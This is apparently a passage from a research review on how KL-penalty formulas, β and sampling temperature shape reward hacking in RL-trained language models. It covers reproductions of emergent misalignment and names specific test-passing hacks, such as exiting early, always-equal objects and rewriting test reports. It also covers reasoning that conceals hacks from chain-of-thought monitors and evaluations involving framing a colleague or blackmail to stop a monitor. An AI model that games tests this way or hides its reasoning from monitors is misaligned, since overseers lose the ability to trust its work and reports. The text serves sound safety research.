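For Qwen with k1 in the loss, training was stable at β = 0.05 and unstable at β = 1. The paper's text and one of its captions give conflicting accounts of the two values in between. The stable runs performed much like runs without a penalty. Shah and colleagues suggest that noise caused the instability, since a term whose gradient averages zero can still make individual updates worse. A larger β amplifies that noise without keeping the policy any closer to the reference model.

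The collapse with k3 in the reward is consistent with the negative gradient in the two-token example. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to bias and high variance. In a small artificial model where they could calculate the exact gradient, k3 in the reward had the largest bias of the four configurations.

They then compared the two stable configurations after 250 training steps. On two mathematics tests, Qwen at β = 0.05 was on average 6.2% more accurate with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. On college physics, chemistry and biology, which were outside the training domain, it was 19.1% more accurate. For Llama, the advantage was larger on mathematics (15.9%) than on the sciences (3.7%). These are relative improvements, so a rise from 50% to 53% accuracy would count as 6%.

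Shah and colleagues also tested the formula for the full gradient by putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss. With Qwen at β = 0.1, k3 performed better in both places than in the loss alone, which supports the explanation that k3's problem comes from omitting half of the gradient. Using k1 in the reward still gave the best results on mathematics, while using k3 in both places gave the best results on the sciences.

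They conclude that configurations with unbiased gradients should be the default. The evidence against k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward is strong, because theory predicts both failures and they appeared in two model families. The advantage of k1 in the reward over k3 in the loss is harder to interpret, because the two penalties can differ in strength at the same β. Accuracy fell as β rose in both configurations, so k3 in the loss could score lower simply because it restrains the policy more.

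Two other results make this explanation plausible. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run without any KL penalty did best. Tang and Munos compared rewards at equal KL divergence instead of equal β and found little difference between k3 in the loss and a correct gradient. They used a much smaller β and measured only training reward, so their results do not settle the question, but a comparison that tuned β separately for each configuration would.

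Shah and colleagues looked for an explanation for the difference in accuracy. With k3 in the loss, the policy stayed closer to the reference model as measured by the forward KL, and with k1 in the reward, its entropy was lower. They say neither observation directly explains the difference.

### Rollouts from an older policy

The formulas so far assume that the current policy generated the rollouts. But pipelines often take several gradient steps on one batch, and asynchronous pipelines generate rollouts with a copy of the policy that may be many updates old. The averages no longer hold when the rollouts come from an older policy.

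In the two-token example, the gradients change if an older policy with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 generated the rollouts while the current policy is still at 0.9 and 0.1. With k1 in the loss, the average gradient is −0.10 instead of zero, and the update pushes the current policy further from both the reference model and the older policy. This happens because minimizing k1 lowers the probability of whatever tokens are in the batch, which moves the current policy away from the one that generated them. With k3 in the loss, the gradient rises from 0.400 to 0.756.

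Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO's KL term lacks the importance weight that would correct for this. The weight, w, is the current policy's probability for the token divided by the older policy's. Their correction multiplies k3 by w before differentiating, which also helps when the rollouts are new. In that case w is 1, but its derivative is ∇log π, so differentiating w · k3 supplies the half of the gradient that k3 alone leaves out. In the two-token example, the corrected gradient is 0.198 for either batch. For longer answers, the weight still corrects only the token-level part.

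Their four variants outperformed GRPO on competition mathematics. With Qwen3-4B, the variants ended between 45% and 59% on the 2024 problems and between 47% and 53% on the 2025 problems, compared with 37.5% and 33.5% for GRPO. But the variants also used different clipping limits, filtered out prompts that were too easy or too hard, and updated the reference model during training, so the gains are weak evidence about the effect of the KL term by itself.

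Neither direction of the divergence was clearly better. In one pair of runs, the forward version scored higher than the reverse version on the 2024 problems (59.4% to 45.4%) but lower on the 2025 problems (47.0% to 52.6%). Each test has only 30 questions.

Shah and colleagues tested asynchronous training with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, with β = 0.005. Training without a KL penalty was unstable at these levels. Using k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilized it, but using k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward did not. Runs with Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics at level 10 showed the same pattern, and k1 in the reward again gave higher accuracy than k3 in the loss.

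A penalty that lowers accuracy in one pipeline can thus prevent collapse in another.

### One estimate for the whole answer

k2 does best in an experiment on diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. These models do not provide a simple probability for each token given the ones before it. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore calculate one approximate log probability for the whole answer and put a single KL estimate for it in the loss.

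They compared the three formulas by training reward on Sudoku puzzles. With k2, the reward rose steadily and ended highest. With k3, it stayed low throughout. With k1, it rose at first, then fluctuated violently and fell to zero.

k3 fails here partly because it contains r itself, not only its logarithm. If the reference model's log probability exceeds the policy's by 0.04 per token, the difference over 250 tokens is 10. k2 is then 50, but k3 is about 22,000. A few such answers can dominate an update, and Ou and colleagues observed rare but extreme spikes in both the k3 estimate and its gradient.

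With k1, the estimated KL divergence became strongly negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be. Their pipeline made eight updates on each batch, so the effect of old rollouts described above may have contributed. They attribute the collapse to the lack of an effective constraint.

This result shows that "GRPO with a KL penalty" can succeed or fail depending on the formula used to estimate the KL, which many papers leave out. It does not show that k2 is better than k3 in ordinary pipelines, where the estimate covers one token at a time and r is rarely so large. The result also comes from one puzzle, and Ou and colleagues did not include k1 in the reward.

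### Two settings that have to match

Many libraries have separate settings for the KL formula and for whether the penalty goes in the loss or the reward. Switching from GRPO's usual k3 in the loss to the traditional PPO penalty, k1 in the reward, requires changing both, although either change alone can look like the full switch. Changing only the formula puts k1 in the loss, which removes the penalty. Changing only the placement puts k3 in the reward, and training with that setup collapsed in every run on mathematics by Shah and colleagues.

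Shah and colleagues tell users which settings put k1 in the reward in three popular libraries. These settings are not necessarily the defaults.

| Library | Place | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| veRL | `use_kl_in_reward=True` | `kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | Leave `use_kl_loss` unset | `kl_estimator="k1"` |
| SkyRL | `use_kl_in_reward=True` | `kl_estimator_type="k1"` |

They add that a fourth library, Prime-RL, seems to have removed the KL term from its loss. Tang and Munos name TRL and Open Instruct among the projects that incorrect gradients might affect. Because libraries change, a library's name may not identify the penalty without the version and both settings.

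If the KL penalty is part of the reward, later normalization of rewards or advantages rescales it, but if the penalty is a separate term in the loss, that normalization leaves it unchanged. The same β can therefore give penalties of different strength, even if both gradients are correct.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SeRL*, adjusted β for a difference of this kind. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with three algorithms, two of which put k1 in the reward while GRPO used k3 as a separate term. They chose a smaller β for k1 because they expected that k1 would otherwise restrain the policy too strongly. The two-token example would suggest the opposite, since k3 in the loss pulls twice as hard there. The relative strength of the two penalties depends on the rest of the pipeline and on how far the policy has moved, so there is no fixed conversion between their β values.

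### What the estimate could do to a hack

A simple calculation shows how much the configuration could affect hacking. Suppose the policy can't solve a problem honestly, a hack scores 1, every other answer scores 0, and the reference model hacks in 1% of its answers. The calculation treats each answer as a single choice between hacking and not hacking, and assumes that the pipeline uses new rollouts and does not divide advantages by their standard deviation. The table gives the hacking rate at which training settles when it starts from the reference model.

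| β | k1 in the reward | k3 in the loss | k1 in the loss | k3 in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 10% | 100% | 6.3% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

At β = 0.3, the final hacking rate is 22%, 70% or 100% depending on how the KL penalty is implemented, which a paper may not mention. Even the two configurations that trained stably differ by 48 points. Neither is always stricter. The forward KL mainly penalizes the policy for abandoning answers that the reference model gives, so k3 in the loss resists a rare hack weakly but prevents it from taking over completely. k1 in the reward restrains the hack more while it spreads, but at a low β the hack displaces almost all other answers.

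With k3 in the reward, the penalty discourages the hack until the policy uses it in about 84% of answers, and encourages the hack above that rate. A run could therefore look well controlled at first and then change abruptly.

If a hack and an honest solution score the same, the optimal policy with k3 in the loss produces them in the same ratio as the reference model. The same is true with the usual penalty.

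These derivations assume an idealized policy, and noise, clipping and long answers would change the numbers. They still show how a KL estimate could distort a comparison between countermeasures. Suppose a paper finds that a new method prevents hacking and a KL penalty does not. If the penalty was k1 in the loss, the baseline effectively had no penalty. Trying more values of β would not reveal the mistake, since every value would appear to fail. If the penalty was k3 in the reward and the run collapsed, even a low hacking rate would not show that the penalty worked.

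A short test can detect both problems. Tang and Munos started a small artificial policy away from its reference and trained it on the KL term alone. The divergence fell with the correct gradient and, more slowly, with k3 in the loss, but rose with k1 in the loss. An experimenter could run the same test on a language model by starting from a checkpoint that has already drifted from the reference and switching off the task reward. If the divergence does not fall, the penalty isn't working.

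None of the studies cited here compares hacking rates between KL estimators. Fang and colleagues do report a clear case of hacking, in a pipeline that rewards each answer for agreeing with the majority of the policy's own answers. When they removed a filter for problems that were too hard or too easy, the policy learned to end every answer with "0". All the answers then agreed and earned full reward, while accuracy on a mathematics test ended at 11.6%, compared with 52.6% with the filter. Their main algorithm puts k1 in the reward, so a penalty with the right average gradient did not prevent this hack at the small β they used. They did not repeat the run with another estimator or a larger β.

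## Can the strength of the KL penalty change a safety finding?

Even a KL penalty with the right gradient needs a coefficient, β, and many pipelines set it to zero. The effect this choice can have shows up in several teams' attempts, using different pipelines, to reproduce the finding that a model that learns to hack its coding tasks can also behave badly in situations unrelated to coding. These experiments measured hacking directly. Most also tested the model's behavior outside the coding tasks, and some measured whether its written reasoning mentioned the hack.

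### The finding and its open reproduction

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the finding in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models in coding environments from Anthropic's production training that contained real loopholes. The models learned about the hacks beforehand, from the prompt or through synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented articles and blog posts describing the hacks. Yudelson and Ivanov, summarizing this work in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, describe strong misalignment across all the evaluations, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors. Preventing the hacking, adding diverse safety training, and inoculation prompting all worked as remedies.

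Researchers outside Anthropic don't know the details of its pipeline, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) rebuilt the experiment with open models and tools in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. They trained the models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit, using code based on the TRL library. DAPO normally has no KL penalty, but they added one and tried β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02.

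The tasks were programming problems that the models could almost never solve without hacking. Three hacks worked on all of them: ending the program before the tests ran, returning an object that compares as equal to anything, and adding a file that changes the test report to "passed". In the main experiment, the prompt included a description of the hacks and a request not to use them.

All four models learned to hack for most values of β, but wider misalignment rose much less consistently, mainly on two tests, Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes adapted versions of both. In Frame Colleague, the model works as a trading assistant and can expand its role by fabricating a compliance violation by a human colleague. In Monitor Disruption, it can use blackmail to stop the deployment of a system that would detect misalignment.

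The four prompted runs that Golechha and colleagues list as showing the most egregious misalignment had average scores of only 4.0% to 6.4%. Part of the difference from Anthropic's result may come from how misalignment was measured. Golechha and colleagues replaced Anthropic's judges with a single stricter one, because the originals had counted gibberish and confusion as misalignment. They also dropped two of Anthropic's six evaluations. Their published averages equal the sum of the other four rates divided by six, so the dropped evaluations apparently still count as zeros. Dividing by four would make every average 1.5 times as high.

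### Whether and how soon the model hacks

The penalty had little effect on whether the models hacked, roughly as the idealized calculation for k3 in the loss predicts. If the reference model hacks in 1% of its answers and the policy can't solve the problem honestly, the policy should end up hacking in about 98% of its answers at β = 0.02 and 99.5% at β = 0.005, because the penalty at these strengths is far too weak to outweigh the reward.

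β had a clearer effect on how soon hacking began. Golechha and colleagues also trained Olmo 32B with several styles of hint and a fourth value of β, 0.1. Runs with a lower β learned to hack faster and more consistently. They do not report how large the delay was, and a small one would be hard to separate from chance. In the SimHack experiments, predictions of when hacking would take over were off by more than 20% even when they were based on five runs.

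Whether a run counts as hacking can also depend on when it ends. In one run, Olmo 32B learned to hack and then stopped hacking. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to near zero before the model learned to hack again, more robustly than the first time. Golechha and colleagues have no explanation for this. An experimenter who ended such a run during the collapse could conclude that its settings had prevented hacking.

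### How visibly it hacks

The more surprising difference was in the reasoning the model writes before its code. Golechha and colleagues compared β = 0 with β = 0.02 for Olmo 7B and Olmo 32B. The two 7B runs hacked at similar rates, but with the penalty the reasoning was much more often unfaithful, meaning it did not match what the code did. Typically the model reasoned as if it were solving the problem and then submitted a hack. The same happened with the 32B model. Golechha and colleagues declined to attribute this to the penalty because they had not repeated the comparison with more seeds.

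In a June 2026 follow-up, UK AISI trained Olmo 32B with three seeds, with and without the KL penalty, and the reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty. In a single pair of runs with Qwen2.5-32B, the share of unfaithful reasoning was about 70% without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. Three seeds are too few to settle the question on their own, but chance is a less likely explanation because both models showed the same pattern.

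This matters for any study that detects hacks by reading the model's reasoning. If nearly all of Qwen's mismatches were hacks that the reasoning did not mention, a monitor that read only the reasoning would catch about 30% of the hacks when the model was trained without the KL penalty and almost none when it was trained with it. The measured hacking rate would fall sharply even though the model hacked just as often.

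UK AISI suspects that the penalty suppresses the sentences that describe the hack. The three hacks are simple enough for the model to write without reasoning about them, so describing them earns no extra reward. Meanwhile, the penalty favours reasoning like the reference model's, which is an earnest attempt at the problem. At β = 0.02, the penalty made up only about 2 to 3% of the total loss, but little else influenced the reasoning.

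Two experiments partly support this explanation. When UK AISI applied the penalty only to the code and not to the reasoning, the share of unfaithful reasoning fell by about half, but not to the level of the runs without a penalty, as it should have if suppressed sentences were the whole cause. In the other experiment, UK AISI kept the penalty on all tokens but subtracted 0.5 from the reward when the reasoning did not match the code. The reasoning became almost entirely faithful, even though a successful hack still earned 4.

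Where the penalty is applied may matter here too. Suppose the reference model's reasoning mentions a hack in 0.1% of samples, and in those samples it writes the hack 90% of the time. When its reasoning doesn't mention a hack, it writes one 0.1% of the time. A penalty on the whole answer, such as k1 in the reward, keeps these two kinds of hack in the same proportions as in the reference model at the optimum, so about 47% of hacks would come with reasoning that mentions them.

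UK AISI put its KL penalty in the loss, as GRPO does. When applied token by token, such a penalty ignores how the reasoning affects the penalty on the code that follows. Once the policy hacks whether or not its reasoning mentions the hack, the penalty pulls the reasoning back towards the reference model's, and only about 0.1% of hacks would come with a mention. The same idealized model gives these percentages for any small positive β, so even a very weak penalty could eventually have the full effect. These results are derivations, and no experiment cited here compares penalties in the loss and in the reward in this way.

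UK AISI concludes that a KL penalty counts as training on the reasoning. Developers who say they do not optimize a model's reasoning should therefore disclose whether they used a KL penalty.

### Does a weaker penalty bring more misalignment?

In the follow-up, UK AISI found that models with fully faithful reasoning had about three times the misalignment rate of models with unfaithful reasoning. The rate was high without the KL penalty, and also with the penalty when a reward for faithfulness was added. This suggests that misalignment depends on the reasoning and not directly on β. This may be because a model that openly reasons about cheating learns something more general than one that has memorized three tricks.

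The March results give less clear support for a link between β and misalignment. The table compares pairs of runs that differ in β with pairs that differ only in seed. "Documents" means the model learned about the hacks through synthetic document finetuning, and "prompt" means the prompt described them.

| Model and source of hack knowledge | What differs | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption | Average score |
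|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | β = 0 or 0.02 | 18% or 18% | 1% or 2% | 4.0% or 4.3% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt (one style of hint) | β = 0 or 0.1 | 24% or 16% | 27% or 10% | 8.6% or 4.4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents | Seed | 65% or 39% | 4% or 10% | 12.8% or 10.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents and prompt | Seed | 44% or 71% | 2% or 3% | 10.1% or 14.8% |
| Olmo 32B, documents | Seed | 25% or 15% | 9% or 15% | 6.3% or 5.7% |

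For Olmo 7B, β made almost no difference to misalignment, even though the penalty made the model's reasoning much less faithful. For Olmo 32B, the misalignment score was about half as high at β = 0.1 as at β = 0. But on Frame Colleague, the two values of β differ by 8 points, while seeds differ by 10 points for Olmo 32B and 26 or 27 for Olmo 7B. Monitor Disruption is the only test where the gap between β values, 17 points, is larger than any gap between seeds.

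The rest of the Olmo 32B sweep does not show a gradual effect either. The 4.4% at β = 0.1 was the third-highest score in the sweep, and the two higher scores were both at β = 0. So no run at β = 0.005 or 0.02 scored above 4.4%, although a gradual effect would have put some of them between 4.4% and 8.6%. Having any penalty may matter more than its exact strength, as the derivation above would suggest, but noise could produce the same pattern.

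In the prompted experiment, Golechha and colleagues compared every run with a baseline in which the hacks did not work. They trained this baseline at β = 0.02, even though some hacking runs used β = 0. Comparisons between the β = 0 runs and the baseline therefore combine the effect of learning to hack with the effect of removing the KL penalty. If removing the penalty raises misalignment by itself, these comparisons overstate the effect of hacking.

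In the experiments with synthetic documents, the baseline and the hacking runs had the same settings, including β = 0. The Olmo 7B baseline drifted slightly towards misalignment without any hacking, so Golechha and colleagues found the increase in misalignment for one of their most misaligned models less clearly significant. A baseline with a different β from the hacking runs could have missed this drift.

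The baseline may also have changed much less than the hacking model did, and matching β would not fix this. A run with the hacks disabled earns little reward on problems that the model almost never solves, and the pipeline skips groups in which every rollout scores the same. A control on easier problems, which the policy could learn to solve without hacking, would help separate the effect of hacking from the effect of being trained at all.

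For most runs, Golechha and colleagues tested a single checkpoint, which they picked by hand from just after hacking peaked. This makes the hacking rates comparable, but runs with a lower β reach that point sooner, so they may have had less training when tested. If misalignment goes up and down between checkpoints, the results may also depend on which checkpoint they happened to pick.

Unfaithful reasoning could also hide misalignment from the tests. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that a model that does not reason openly about its goals may be harder to catch. In the version of Monitor Disruption that Jose and Stastny use, a misaligned reasoning trace is enough for an answer to count as misaligned. If a KL penalty makes the reasoning sound innocent, the misalignment score could fall while the model's actions stay the same. An evaluation that scored only actions would avoid this problem.

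A cleaner experiment would train models with the hacks working or disabled, each at β = 0 and β = 0.02, using several seeds for each of the four combinations. It would fix the choice of checkpoint in advance. Researchers could then directly compare the effect of hacking at the two values of β.

### Inoculation and pipelines without a penalty

β may also have affected the test of a countermeasure. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six variants of the prompt, from requests to hack to statements that hacking is misaligned, with one run for each. The model learned to hack with every variant, and soonest when the prompt asked for it. Anthropic had found that inoculation prompting prevented wider misalignment. Here the highest rates on Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption came from runs with inoculation prompts.

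All six runs used a KL penalty of β = 0.02, and Golechha and colleagues note that misalignment seemed higher without a penalty in their later sweeps. If the penalty had already kept misalignment low, inoculation had little left to prevent, which could explain a finding of no effect but not why the rates were highest with inoculation. Those higher rates could be due to chance, since each prompt had only one run.

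Jose and Stastny did find the protective effect. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, using five runs per condition in the prompted setting. Misalignment rose as the models learned to hack. Inoculated models also hacked, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that never learned to hack. So the finding and the countermeasure both hold in at least one open pipeline. But the two teams used different models, algorithms, problems and judges, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to β.

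Yudelson and Ivanov show that removing the KL penalty is not enough to produce wider misalignment. They trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 without the penalty on a varied set of hackable environments, and did not describe the hacks in the prompt or in synthetic documents. Both models learned to hack, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first. Yet both scored close to zero for misalignment on Anthropic's six evaluations, except that Kimi sometimes failed Monitor Disruption, as it had before training.

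Yudelson and Ivanov list the lack of a KL penalty among the possible reasons for this result. But based on the pattern UK AISI found, models that hack openly and train without a penalty should show more misalignment. The lack of synthetic documents is another possible reason, although Anthropic and UK AISI both saw some misalignment without them. The models are unlikely to be immune to misalignment, because both became misaligned after supervised training on bad examples.

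### Is a KL penalty just early stopping?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a larger KL penalty acted like early stopping, which suggests that β should matter less than this. Whatever the penalty, the score from the "gold" reward model followed the same curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under RL was approximately

R(d) = d · (a − b log d)

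where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score rises, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls as the policy exploits the proxy.

At a given distance from the initial policy, policies trained with the penalty earned a higher proxy reward but no higher gold score. By this measure, they exploited the proxy more. The experimenters left the penalty out of all their other RL runs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also describes a theoretical case where a weaker penalty is better. If very large errors in the reward are rare enough, the optimal policy's true quality can rise without limit as the penalty weakens.

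UK AISI's runs had the same hacking rate but different reasoning, which suggests that the KL penalty did more than stop training early. This is compatible with the result that a KL penalty acts like early stopping when measured by gold score, because a gold score measures only the quality of an answer and could stay the same while the reasoning changed. A penalty can act like early stopping in how much a policy exploits its reward and still change how openly the policy does so.

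*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* reports an effect on reasoning that at first seems to be the opposite. In its experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle, accuracy with GRPO was best at β = 0.0075 and 0.01 and much worse at 0.04. Reducing β below 0.0075 did not improve accuracy. But as β fell, the answers became shorter, and some contained no reasoning.

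The paper attributes the short answers to GRPO giving every answer equal weight, which makes each token count for more in a short correct answer than in a long one. (Among wrong answers, the same weighting penalizes each token of a long answer less, which is why other researchers describe it as a bias towards length.) The weighting can't be the whole explanation, because DAPO, which weights all tokens equally, also produced noticeably shorter answers when it had no KL penalty and only two rollouts per prompt. Giving more reward for the correct format countered the tendency towards short answers in GRPO.

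So a weak penalty led to less reasoning in the puzzle runs and to more candid reasoning in the Olmo runs. Both results make sense if the penalty mainly keeps the reasoning similar to the reference model's. The reference model writes out steps that try to solve the problem, and the penalty preserves those steps whether or not the final answer depends on them. A study would then find that a stronger penalty reduces hacking if it counts missing reasoning as hacking, or if its monitor looks for admissions in the reasoning. In the Olmo 7B runs, however, the models submitted hacked code at a similar rate with and without the penalty.

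## How does sampling temperature change the measured rate of reward hacking?

A study of reward hacking uses at least two sampling temperatures, one to generate rollouts during training and one to test the finished model. The training temperature affects whether the policy ever samples a hack that the update can reinforce, and the evaluation temperature affects how often a learned hack appears in the model's answers. None of the experiments cited here measures hacking at different training temperatures, so conclusions about that effect are inferences from the mathematics and from results on accuracy and entropy. One experiment does measure hacking at two evaluation temperatures.

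### Whether the policy finds the hack

The formula that turns logits into probabilities, known as the softmax, divides every logit by the temperature τ. For a choice between two tokens, one of which has probability p at τ = 1, it gives that token the probability

p(τ) = p^(1/τ) / ( p^(1/τ) + (1 − p)^(1/τ) )

Suppose a hack depends on a single choice of this kind, and at τ = 1 the policy picks the token that leads to the hack 0.09% of the time. Wong and colleagues' untrained model hacked or tried to hack at that rate. The table shows what happens with 256 rollouts per batch if the policy stays fixed.

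| τ | Probability of the hack | Batches with at least one hack | Expected hacks in 200 steps | 200-step runs with no hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.29% | 52% | 148 | Almost none |
| 1.0 | 0.09% | 21% | 46 | Almost none |
| 0.8 | 0.016% | 3.9% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 0.6 | 0.00084% | 0.21% | 0.4 | 65% |

At τ = 0.6, the policy samples the hack about once in 465 batches, so about two thirds of 200-step runs never sample it, and three seeds would all miss it 27% of the time. A run that shows no hacking may therefore simply never have sampled the hack. If a paper trained its baseline at τ = 1 and its treated runs at τ = 0.6, the temperature alone could explain the difference in hacking rates.

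Most hacks take more than one token, so the effect of temperature depends on where the unlikely choices are. Splitting the hack into two choices of 3% each changes little, since its probability at τ = 0.6 is 0.00092%. But suppose the hack starts with a token that has a probability of 1.2% and then needs 50 more tokens of code, each of which the policy gets right 95% of the time. At τ = 1, the total is again 0.09%. At τ = 0.6, the start is rarer but the policy writes the code more reliably, so the hack's probability falls only to 0.043%. At τ = 1.2, the probability is also lower than at τ = 1, at 0.039%, because the policy makes more mistakes in the code.

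Top-p sampling can rule out the hack. In the one-choice example, a top-p of 0.95 leaves only the honest token, so the hack does not appear at any temperature in the table.

An experimenter can reduce this uncertainty by measuring the untrained model's hacking rate with the training run's exact sampling settings. At a rate of 0.00084%, one hack would appear in about 120,000 samples on average, so it also helps to record how many hacks each run samples. In an example run from EleutherAI, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. A slow rise suggests that the policy sampled some exploits but training reinforced them weakly, while a measure that stays at zero could mean that the policy never sampled one.

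Deng and colleagues measured hacking while varying the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 64, though they did not vary temperature. Hacking took over sooner with more rollouts, as one would expect if sampling limits discovery. More rollouts also give a lone hack a larger normalized advantage, so discovery may not be the only reason. However, a policy with a higher hacking rate before training could take much longer to start hacking in half its rollouts. The initial rate affects how soon the policy samples a hack, but it doesn't determine how fast the hack spreads afterwards.

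### Entropy collapse can lock a hack in or out

The training temperature also affects how long the policy keeps trying different answers. *What Broke & Why* describes entropy collapse as a feedback loop. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of tokens that led to success, which lowers entropy. The policy then explores less and finds fewer new successes, so later updates reinforce an even narrower set of answers.

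If most solutions are honest when entropy falls, hacks become rarer and the run may not develop reward hacking. This protection is weakest on problems the policy can't solve, because a hack there still gets a large advantage if the policy samples one.

If hacks dominate first, honest attempts disappear instead. Suppose the policy hacks 99% of the time at τ = 1. Then 15% of 16-rollout groups contain at least one honest attempt at τ = 1, but only 0.75% do at τ = 0.6. If the developer now introduces a fixed penalty for hacking, GRPO cancels it in all the other groups, because every rollout receives it. A countermeasure that would have worked from the first step could therefore fail because it started too late.

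*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) did not vary temperature, but it measured entropy and reward hacking. It trained three versions of a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers and uses its own coefficient β to keep the model close to a reference model. It then trained each version with reinforcement learning on a learned reward and measured hacking as the gap between that reward and true accuracy on school mathematics. The versions trained with a higher β had lower entropy and hacked the reward faster. The suggested reason is that low-entropy policies write answers unlike those the reward model learned to score.

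Low entropy may not be the cause, however, since β changes other properties of the model too. The paper's theoretical argument also doesn't support its claim that entropy falls as β rises. It relies on a result that entropy never rises as 1/β rises, so entropy never falls as β rises.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of training temperatures. He and colleagues trained an early version of their 32B reasoning model on mathematics at temperatures of 1.0 and 0.6, with 16 rollouts per prompt, and tested both models at 0.6 on competition problems. The run at 0.6 started with lower entropy and learned more slowly. They report that at low temperatures entropy either starts extremely low or falls to near zero within about 100 steps, after which learning stagnates. Higher temperatures gave lower accuracy early in training but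 larger gains later. *Scaling Up RL* reports the same pattern: training at a higher temperature started with a lower reward than training at 0.6 but eventually overtook it.

Both experiments measured task performance, not hacking. Both runs in the Skywork comparison used adaptive entropy control, which adds an entropy bonus whenever entropy falls below a target of 0.2. The bonus may have partly compensated for the low temperature, so temperature could have a larger effect without it. If the task had contained a rare hack, the higher temperature might have helped the policy discover that too.

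Two runs with the same temperature can differ greatly in entropy. When He and colleagues took two or four gradient steps on each batch instead of one, entropy became very small within a few training steps and accuracy no longer improved consistently. Changing the number of prompts per batch from 16 to 64, or the rollouts per prompt from 4 to 16, made little difference.

A fixed entropy bonus was hard to tune. With a coefficient of 0.0001, entropy still collapsed, but at 0.0005 or more it eventually rose sharply and the model broke down. With the same coefficient of 0.001, entropy fell on one mathematics dataset and rose on another.

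He et al. describe one result as a form of reward hacking, but temperature did not cause it. When the training update excluded answers cut off by the length limit, accuracy rose among finished answers but fell overall, and more answers hit the limit.

Papers should plot entropy beside the hacking rate for every run. If entropy approaches zero before any rollout hacks, the low hacking rate is weak evidence that a countermeasure works, because the policy may have stopped exploring. If entropy falls while hacking rises, the hack is probably displacing other answers. The entropy curves should all use the same temperature, since the same policy has different entropy at different temperatures. For example, a 70–30 choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.61 nats at τ = 1 and 0.49 nats at τ = 0.6.

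### When the policy earns reward for confidence

A policy can hack some rewards without having to discover an exploit. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5B model on 6,753 programming problems with four rewards based on the model's confidence, without running any tests on its code. One of these rewards, token entropy, is higher when the model's average entropy is lower. The policy can raise it by becoming more certain, whether or not its code works.

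Training collapsed at temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The average answer shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,300 or fewer. Accuracy improved at first and then fell. The table gives peak and final accuracy for the lowest and highest temperatures.

| Reward | τ = 0.8: peak | τ = 0.8: final | τ = 1.2: peak | τ = 1.2: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 11.0% |
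| Token entropy | 15.9% | 12.8% | 15.2% | 11.7% |
| Trajectory entropy | 15.2% | 12.9% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| Probability disparity | 15.6% | 13.4% | 15.6% | 11.8% |

For all four rewards, the run at temperature 1.2 ended with lower accuracy than the run at 0.8. The differences are small, and the runs may not have stopped at the same step, but there is no sign that a higher temperature protects against this collapse. Jin and colleagues still recommend a high temperature for developers who use confidence rewards only briefly, early in training.

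They call the collapse reward hacking, which fits the definition used here because the policy raised its reward while getting worse at the task. However, they tracked accuracy, answer length and entropy rather than counting hacks. With a reward from real tests, GRPO at τ = 1 kept its entropy high and its answers at about 5,300 tokens, so the confidence rewards caused the collapse.

The collapse also seems to have taken different forms at the default setting of τ = 1 with 16 rollouts. For three of the rewards, Jin and colleagues describe answers shrinking in one comparison and growing to the length limit in another. A study that detected hacking by looking for short answers would miss the cases where answers grew.

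### Restoring entropy after a collapse

Once the policy has collapsed, a developer can raise the sampling temperature or change the policy itself. In *Internalize the Temperature*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared these options using Qwen3 base models trained on mathematics until average token entropy was below 0.08. In one condition, they resumed training with the rollout temperature raised to 1.2. In another, which they call policy reheating, they first trained the model to match its own output distribution at temperature 1.2, so that it produced more varied answers without a higher sampling temperature. They then resumed ordinary reinforcement learning.

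Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was as follows.

| Model | Ordinary training | Rollout temperature raised to 1.2 | Policy reheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.4% | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.3% | 35.9% | 36.6% |

Both methods helped a little, but neither result measures hacking. Reheating keeps the model's ranking of possible next tokens and makes the less likely ones more probable. In a choice between two tokens, one with a probability of one in a million becomes ten times as likely at a temperature of 1.2. Reheating could bring back a hack that the policy lost when its entropy fell, or bring back honest attempts if the policy had come to hack almost every time.

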